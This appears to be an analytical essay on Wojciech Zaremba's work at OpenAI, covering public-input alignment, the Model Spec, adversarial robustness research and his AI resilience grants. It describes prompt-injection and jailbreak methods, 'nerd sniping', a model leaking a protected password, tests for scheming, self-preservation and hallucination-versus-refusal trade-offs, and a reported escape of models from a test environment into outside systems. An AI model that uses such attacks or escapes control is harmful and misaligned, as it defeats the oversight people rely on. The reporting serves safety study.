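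Participants then judged which of two cards was wiser for a given situation. Each judgment became a link from one card to another, and the links formed a "moral graph" in which the cards people consider wisest rank highest. In a trial with 500 Americans, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not ranked highest. On abortion, values from women who had sought advice about having an abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled those women as experts.

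The satisfaction figures are encouraging, but they measure how people felt about the process, not how a model built on the graph would behave. Despite the project's name, Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model for future work. The method also assumes that people with opposed moral views can agree on which values are wiser, and three questions put to Americans are a weak test of that assumption.

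### What the teams found

Zaremba's credited role had shrunk by the time OpenAI published the findings on 16 January 2024. Eloundou and Teddy Lee, a product manager, wrote the report, and Zaremba appears only in the acknowledgements.

Many teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. A model trained on public opinion can therefore become outdated, because its training reflects opinion at a single point in time. OpenAI concluded that a good process should look for deeper values that change slowly, and also run often enough to detect real shifts. The value cards were an attempt to find those deeper values.

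Recruitment was another difficulty. Some teams found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and that optimists were more enthusiastic about AI model behaviour in general. Most teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access. In the Philippines, the team from Rappler, a news organisation, held discussions online and in person, and found that speech-recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper had trouble transcribing Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. A process that depends on such tools records some people's opinions less accurately than others'.

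Some participants were nervous about letting AI help write policy and wanted to know when it was being used. The Collective Dialogues and Deliberation at Scale teams both found that, after taking part, participants were more likely to think that ordinary people could help guide AI.

### From the grants to the Model Spec

OpenAI set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. In January 2024 the team had two members, Eloundou and Lee. Later that year OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. This gave the team a text that public input could change. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people.

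OpenAI published the main results in August 2025 in *Collective alignment*, by Eloundou, Mitchell Gordon, Eddie Zhang and Sandhini Agarwal. Eloundou and Agarwal had been Zaremba's co-authors in 2023, but *Collective alignment* does not list him as a contributor or acknowledge him.

The team recruited about 1,000 people who could read English from 19 countries, roughly a third of them living in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and the two sets of rankings matched about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

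The 80% figure probably overstates how well the Model Spec captures people's preferences. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of its agreement with people may have come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the training likely influenced how the model interpreted the rules.

The team tried two methods of turning the disagreements into amendments. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported those changes. The researcher caught things the automated method missed, such as a wish for the assistant to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher could not read responses from a million people.

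OpenAI then decided internally which changes to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It rejected a popular request for more tailored political content because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and it postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults. The Model Spec update of 12 September 2025 included "several other improvements" based on the public input, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The notes on the three later updates, up to August 2026, don't mention the process.

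This was not a democratic process by the definition Zaremba and his co-authors wrote in 2023. The participants were diverse, but they never discussed the issues with each other and didn't decide the outcome. The method was closer to what Altman described to Perrigo in November 2023, when he said AI "can just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences". But unlike the three grant projects above, it led to changes in the rules for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

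The team's 2026 work continued to focus on individual preferences. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released about 15,000 criteria for good and bad replies to 986 requests, most of them written or rated by the same participants. People rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). In a follow-up study, 982 people preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, which is better than chance but not good enough to replace asking people.

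The criteria do show why people prefer a reply, which a ranking cannot. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary, and another was to include the Islamic context. Both had positive average ratings. The shorter version of the dataset includes neither, because it keeps at most four compatible criteria per request, chosen mainly by average rating. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. Bridging was supposed to prevent this, since a high average, like policy 1's high total, can hide a group that strongly objects.

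In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* said the company was still investing in collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. The post also says that any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec and that a broad set of internal stakeholders approves the final version.

### Publicity and "participation washing"

A VentureBeat columnist who heard about the Collective Alignment team from an OpenAI press officer in January 2024 "immediately giggled" and asked whether the effort was more than a PR stunt. Eloundou conceded that many people would call the goal a "moonshot", but said that democracy itself is messy and that people keep revising its rules. Lee also compared the work to democracy, as a continual effort, and said, "We won't solve it." The columnist ended up applauding the attempt. In these answers, Eloundou and Lee were candid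 about how hard the task is, but they didn't say what OpenAI would do if the public wanted something that cost it money.

A more specific charge is "participation washing", which means inviting people to take part so that a decision looks democratic while keeping all the power to make it. In 2023, Zaremba and his co-authors listed it among the things that can undermine a democratic process and asked applicants to guard against it. But the teams could do little about its most obvious source, which was that OpenAI did not have to act on their findings.

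OpenAI's best defence is that it said from the start that the results were not binding and that the program should complement government regulation, not replace it. It also published data from the 2025 study and disclosed that it had rejected some of the public's proposals. It would have had little reason to disclose those rejections if it had wanted only publicity.

There was also a serious argument for the refusal on political content. Participants judged one reply at a time, and someone who likes a persuasive message written for a single voter may not have considered the effect of a campaign sending ten million of them. But the 2023 definition already included a remedy, deliberation. OpenAI could have explained the danger to participants, let them debate it and asked them again. Instead, its staff weighed the risk in an internal review, and OpenAI acknowledges that it never showed participants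 the final proposals.

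## From robust models to a resilient society: his safety work in 2025 and 2026

Rules for how a model should behave, even those shaped by public consultation, do little good if someone can trick the model into breaking them. Zaremba first worked on this weakness in 2013, at the start of his doctorate. He returned to it in 2025 with a defence that usually got stronger as the model did more reasoning. By 2026 he was arguing that, in addition to safe models, society needs protection that doesn't depend on them.

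### Small changes that fool a network

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked how little one has to change a picture before a network mislabels it. An image x is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and f(x) is the label that the network f gives it. For a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that produces it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

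Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Finding the exact answer is hard, so they minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l) instead. The loss is low when the network gives label l a high score, and they searched for a value of c that gave a small change but still made the network output l.

They found such a change for every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled one set of altered photographs "ostrich", although a person could hardly tell them from the originals. They called these altered inputs adversarial examples.

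More surprisingly, many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design, or networks trained on entirely different pictures. On handwritten digits, the changes designed for a network with 200 units in each hidden layer averaged 0.065 per pixel. They fooled that network every time, and a network with half as many units 20.3% of the time. Changes designed for the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time, so an attacker could not count on an attack transferring. Random noise of a larger size, 0.1, fooled neither network. The danger comes from someone searching for the network's weak points. Because attacks sometimes transfer, that person can search on a different network from the one they want to fool.

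Szegedy and colleagues also added adversarial examples to the training data, which slightly improved a small network's accuracy on new digits. Later researchers developed this into adversarial training, the strongest defence so far. Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss over its examples, whereas adversarial training minimises the average of max L(f(t(x)), y), where L is the loss, f is the model, x is an example, y is the right answer, and the maximum is over a set T of alterations t. The model is therefore trained on the worst alteration of each example. However, the defender has to know which alterations to include in T, and attackers keep inventing ones outside it.

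### More reasoning as a defence

Eleven years after the first paper, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, quoted the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's verdict that his field "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". Making models bigger had helped little, and they tested whether inference-time compute, the computation a model spends on reasoning before it answers, would help more. This defence does not require a list of attacks.

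They varied how much reasoning effort they requested from two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They did not train the models against the attacks in the study or tell them what kind of attack to expect. They measured how often attacks succeeded as the attacker's resources and the model's reasoning increased.

The cleanest tests used arithmetic. The model had to solve a problem such as 72 × 77 and ignore a marked block of text, which the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. In one logged case, the block contained a series of multiplications and a claim that the answer was 42. In its written reasoning, the model considered following the pattern, worked out that only the problem outside the block counted, and answered 66 × 53 = 3,498.

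In these arithmetic tests, for any fixed amount of attacking text, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. Sometimes it rose first, because a model with very little reasoning could not carry out the attacker's instruction to multiply by seven. The researchers also planted hostile instructions in web pages that the model had to read, and more reasoning cut the success rate to zero in most settings. This matters for AI agents, which read pages written by strangers and act on a user's behalf.

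Human attackers were harder to stop. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They kept going until they had 20 successful attacks at each level, and the researchers then tried each attack at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
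| Success rate of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level of reasoning doubled the work an attacker had to do, which is useful, but a determined person will make 23 attempts. The improvement is also uneven, with almost no change between levels 2 and 4, and each average is based on only 20 successes.

Zaremba and colleagues reported several other exceptions. An attacker who could edit the numbers that represent words inside the model, which ordinary users cannot do, succeeded nearly every time when there were no limits on the edits. A more practical attack persuades the model to reason less. It worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview, and a monitor could catch it by checking for unusually short reasoning.

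At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. The researchers think the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, and they call deliberately causing this "nerd sniping". Giving a model more room to reason helps, but a long chain of reasoning doesn't guarantee that a particular answer is safe.

The most important exception concerns vague rules. When a second AI model rewrote harmful requests to sound innocent, it soon got a reply that the automatic grader counted as harmful, however much reasoning the target model did. Zaremba and colleagues blame the grader more than the target model, because many of the rewritten requests asked for information with legitimate uses, and answering them may not have broken OpenAI's policies. That is a fair defence of the model, but it is less reassuring about the policies,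 because people with bad intentions can also leave those intentions out of their requests.

The paper compares the model to a judge and its rules to the law. More time to think makes the judge more reliable when the law is clear, but it can't fix a badly written law. The public-input projects had a similar limit, because people agreed most readily on clauses that left little to interpret. A model with a clear rule and plenty of time to apply it is now fairly hard to trick, and the difficult part is writing rules for unclear cases.

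The results also bear on Zaremba's suggestion in 2021 that safety and capability may be the same thing, because a single setting made a model both better at mathematics and harder to trick. Zaremba and colleagues acknowledge that critics could call this "safetywashing", or presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They answer that more capable models had tended to do worse on similar tests, so robustness does not come automatically with capability.

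Wu, Xiang and colleagues soon found a limit to the defence. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) confirmed that smaller, openly available models also resist attacks better when they reason for longer. But if outsiders can see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently makes the model less robust. Zaremba's team had scored only final answers, so a developer who shows the reasoning to users or passes it on to other software can't rely on the original result.

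*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes an explanation for when extra reasoning helps a model resist attacks. Extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. Even light training on attacked data increases the benefit. This undercuts the most attractive part of the January 2025 paper, the prospect of a defence that works without anticipating attacks. The o1 models in that study had no training on the specific attacks, but they did have general safety training, which may partly explain why reasoning helped them so much.

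### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

A lab that designs a model, its defences and the tests of those defences can easily miss its own mistakes. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results that August. Each company relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

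OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, the companies looked for problems such as flattery, self-preservation, help with misuse and abilities that could undermine oversight.

The most quoted result concerned hallucination, in which a model states false information as fact. On hard factual questions, without web browsing, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but hallucinated more. OpenAI took the refusals as a sign that the Claude models were aware of their uncertainty, but noted that their accuracy was still low when they did answer.

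Which habit is safer depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with the good a correct one does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while a bolder one refuses 10 and gets 40 right and 50 wrong. The bolder model gives 25 more correct answers but 35 more false ones, so the cautious model is better if a false answer does more than about 0.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good. That is surely the case for medical advice, but perhaps not for a pub quiz.

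The exchange also tested whether reasoning helps in settings beyond Zaremba's own experiments. Reasoning models tended to do best overall, but the Claude models did better against one set of attacks with reasoning switched off. Opus 4 also did better without reasoning on tests for scheming, which means deceptively pursuing a hidden aim. In one case, Opus 4 had to protect a password. It correctly identified the attack in its reasoning and concluded that it should return nothing, but its reply revealed the password while explaining why it was returning nothing.

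OpenAI called it "critical for the field and for the world" that laboratories hold each other accountable. Competing laboratories have the skill and a commercial reason to find faults in each other's models, but when each is about to publish a report on the other, both also have a reason to soften their criticism. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions, partly because it knew its own models better and had built many of the tests around them. The exchange was also voluntary, so either company could decline to repeat it after an embarrassing result.

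### Fire, electricity and AI

Zaremba's later work at the OpenAI Foundation starts from a different limit, which is that making one company's models extremely hard to misuse does not make other companies' models safer or protect people's jobs. He told Heath in June 2026 that even the safest models from OpenAI would not "solve the problem of jobs" disappearing.

That month Zaremba set out his case in *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay for the Foundation. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought the benefits of AI depended mainly on solving technical alignment. He still considers alignment critical, but now sees it as "only one part of the puzzle". The other parts include independent research, public infrastructure, coordination between companies and new kinds of expertise.

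His main argument is historical. Fire kept people warm and cooked their food, but it also burned down cities, and over time societies developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire departments and building codes. Electricity followed the same course. After Edison's Pearl Street Station began supplying Manhattan in 1882, electricity caused fires and electrocutions, and some cities debated giving it up. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories and a national code gradually made it safe enough for a child to switch on a light.

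Zaremba wants to build the equivalent for AI in four areas:

- Biosecurity, to make engineered pandemics harder to start and easier to detect and treat.
- Cybersecurity, with a focus on important organisations that can't afford strong defences of their own.
- Model safety, including independent evaluators, public infrastructure for checking models in use, and alignment research.
- The effects of AI on young people, beginning with independent research.

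Taylor's list of areas in March did not include cybersecurity. The Foundation treats AI's effect on jobs as part of the same agenda but addresses it through a separate program.

The comparison works well for harms that spread through a whole society. An early-warning system for new diseases is useful whichever company's model helped design the pathogen, and equally useful if the disease is natural. Such protection also covers harms from models that anyone can download and alter, which no laboratory can supervise.

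Zaremba went further in the interview, telling Heath that there is "no way to align fire", or electricity either, and that "we need to be resilient to the outcomes". Taken literally, this would make his own model-safety program pointless. Fire also differs from the models he describes in the essay, which might "break out", deceive people or pursue "goals beyond their design", because it has no goals and does not look for ways around barriers.

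His 2013 paper shows why this matters. Random noise had little effect on the digit classifiers, but much smaller changes found by deliberate search fooled them completely. Fire is more like the random noise, because engineers can study how it usually spreads and build for that. A capable AI system with an aim of its own may search for whatever the engineers overlooked. *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported a real case in July, in which a combination of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked into outside systems.

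The history of electricity also supports looking beyond alignment less strongly than Zaremba suggests. Insulation and circuit breakers are parts of the electrical system itself, which means much of the improvement came from changing the technology. Alignment is AI's closest equivalent to insulation. And because people can train an AI system to pursue certain goals, which they can't do with fire, alignment deserves more work than the analogy implies. The sensible reading of his remark is that aligning one company's models will not determine what everyone else does with AI.

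Societies learned to control fire after many disasters that they survived. Zaremba says the one critical difference with AI is speed, because societies had millennia to adapt to fire and decades to adapt to electricity, but have only years for AI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board in September 2026, is more worried. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. If he is right, the usual practice of writing safety codes after accidents will not work for the worst ones.

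Heath mentions that Zaremba was using *House on Fire*, the epidemiologist William Foege's memoir about the eradication of smallpox, as a guidebook for the program. The book is an inspiring model for a large public campaign, but it fits oddly with the argument about fire, because Foege's campaign eradicated smallpox rather than making society resilient to it.

### The grants and where the money comes from

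In the June essay, Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants and would announce them soon. The Foundation has not said how it will split its $25 billion commitment between resilience and curing diseases, and has given no date beyond "the years ahead". It expected to spend at least $1 billion across all its programs in the first year.

In August 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation for detecting new pathogens. Its announcement doesn't mention Zaremba's program by name, but the grant closely fits his biosecurity priorities. SecureBio reads the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs, so it can find pathogens that are not on any list of known threats. It plans to cut the time from collecting a sample to a usable result from fourteen days to three, and to take swabs in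 three more cities. An infection that doubles every three days would grow about 25-fold in fourteen days but only twofold in three, so the faster result could make a large difference to the response. SecureBio says that protecting a whole country would take far more money.

The full list of resilience grants had still not appeared by the autumn. On 1 October, the June essay remained the latest item under AI Resilience on the OpenAI Foundation's home page, and none of the ten posts on a later Foundation news list announced any such grants. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes awards to 14 projects on economic opportunity and "societal resilience", but the company funded those awards, not the Foundation.

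The Foundation holds a stake in OpenAI that the company valued at roughly $130 billion when it restructured in 2025, a thousand times the first resilience grants. This raises the objection that Zaremba's staff, whose budget rises and falls with the company's fortunes, may hesitate to fund research that would embarrass OpenAI or campaigns for laws that would slow it down, even if nobody tells them not to.

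The arrangement has some merit, because if AI spreads quickly, the need for protection grows and so does the money to pay for it. But a disaster caused by OpenAI's own models would probably destroy much of the value of its shares, leaving less money when people might need it most.

Zaremba does not discuss the conflict of interest in his essay. The best practical reply comes from SecureBio, a grantee that also evaluates OpenAI's models for biological risks. Its evaluation team has its own leadership and budget, the Foundation's money can pay only for detection, and the grant places no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may publish. These are good terms, and the Foundation could offer them to every grantee. But they don't stop a grantee from wanting its funding renewed or affect which organisations the Foundation chooses.

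OpenAI's restructuring provides another safeguard. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured from the company. The most important, in its view, requires the new corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in decisions about safety and security. That duty would apply to a decision to delay a dangerous model, but it does not cover the Foundation's choice of which critics to fund.

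### The calls to slow down

Zaremba's point about speed suggests that society could build its defences faster or that laboratories could develop AI more slowly. His essay deals only with the first option. Heath took the word "resilience" to imply that Zaremba and OpenAI were comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable, something for people to withstand.

The second response gained considerable support soon afterwards. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, July 2026) described why each laboratory finds it hard to act alone. American companies and officials fear that a one-sided slowdown would give China the lead, and roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI. Most of the Foundation's prospective budget is in OpenAI shares, so it is also financially exposed to those expectations.

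In September OpenAI said it would slow development "when necessary" and called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Zaremba does not appear to have taken a public position on the calls for a slowdown that autumn. His program could still contribute, because shared standards need independent evaluators who can tell when a model meets the criteria for slowing or stopping. He has promised to fund such evaluators, though a grant alone would not give them the power to stop a release.
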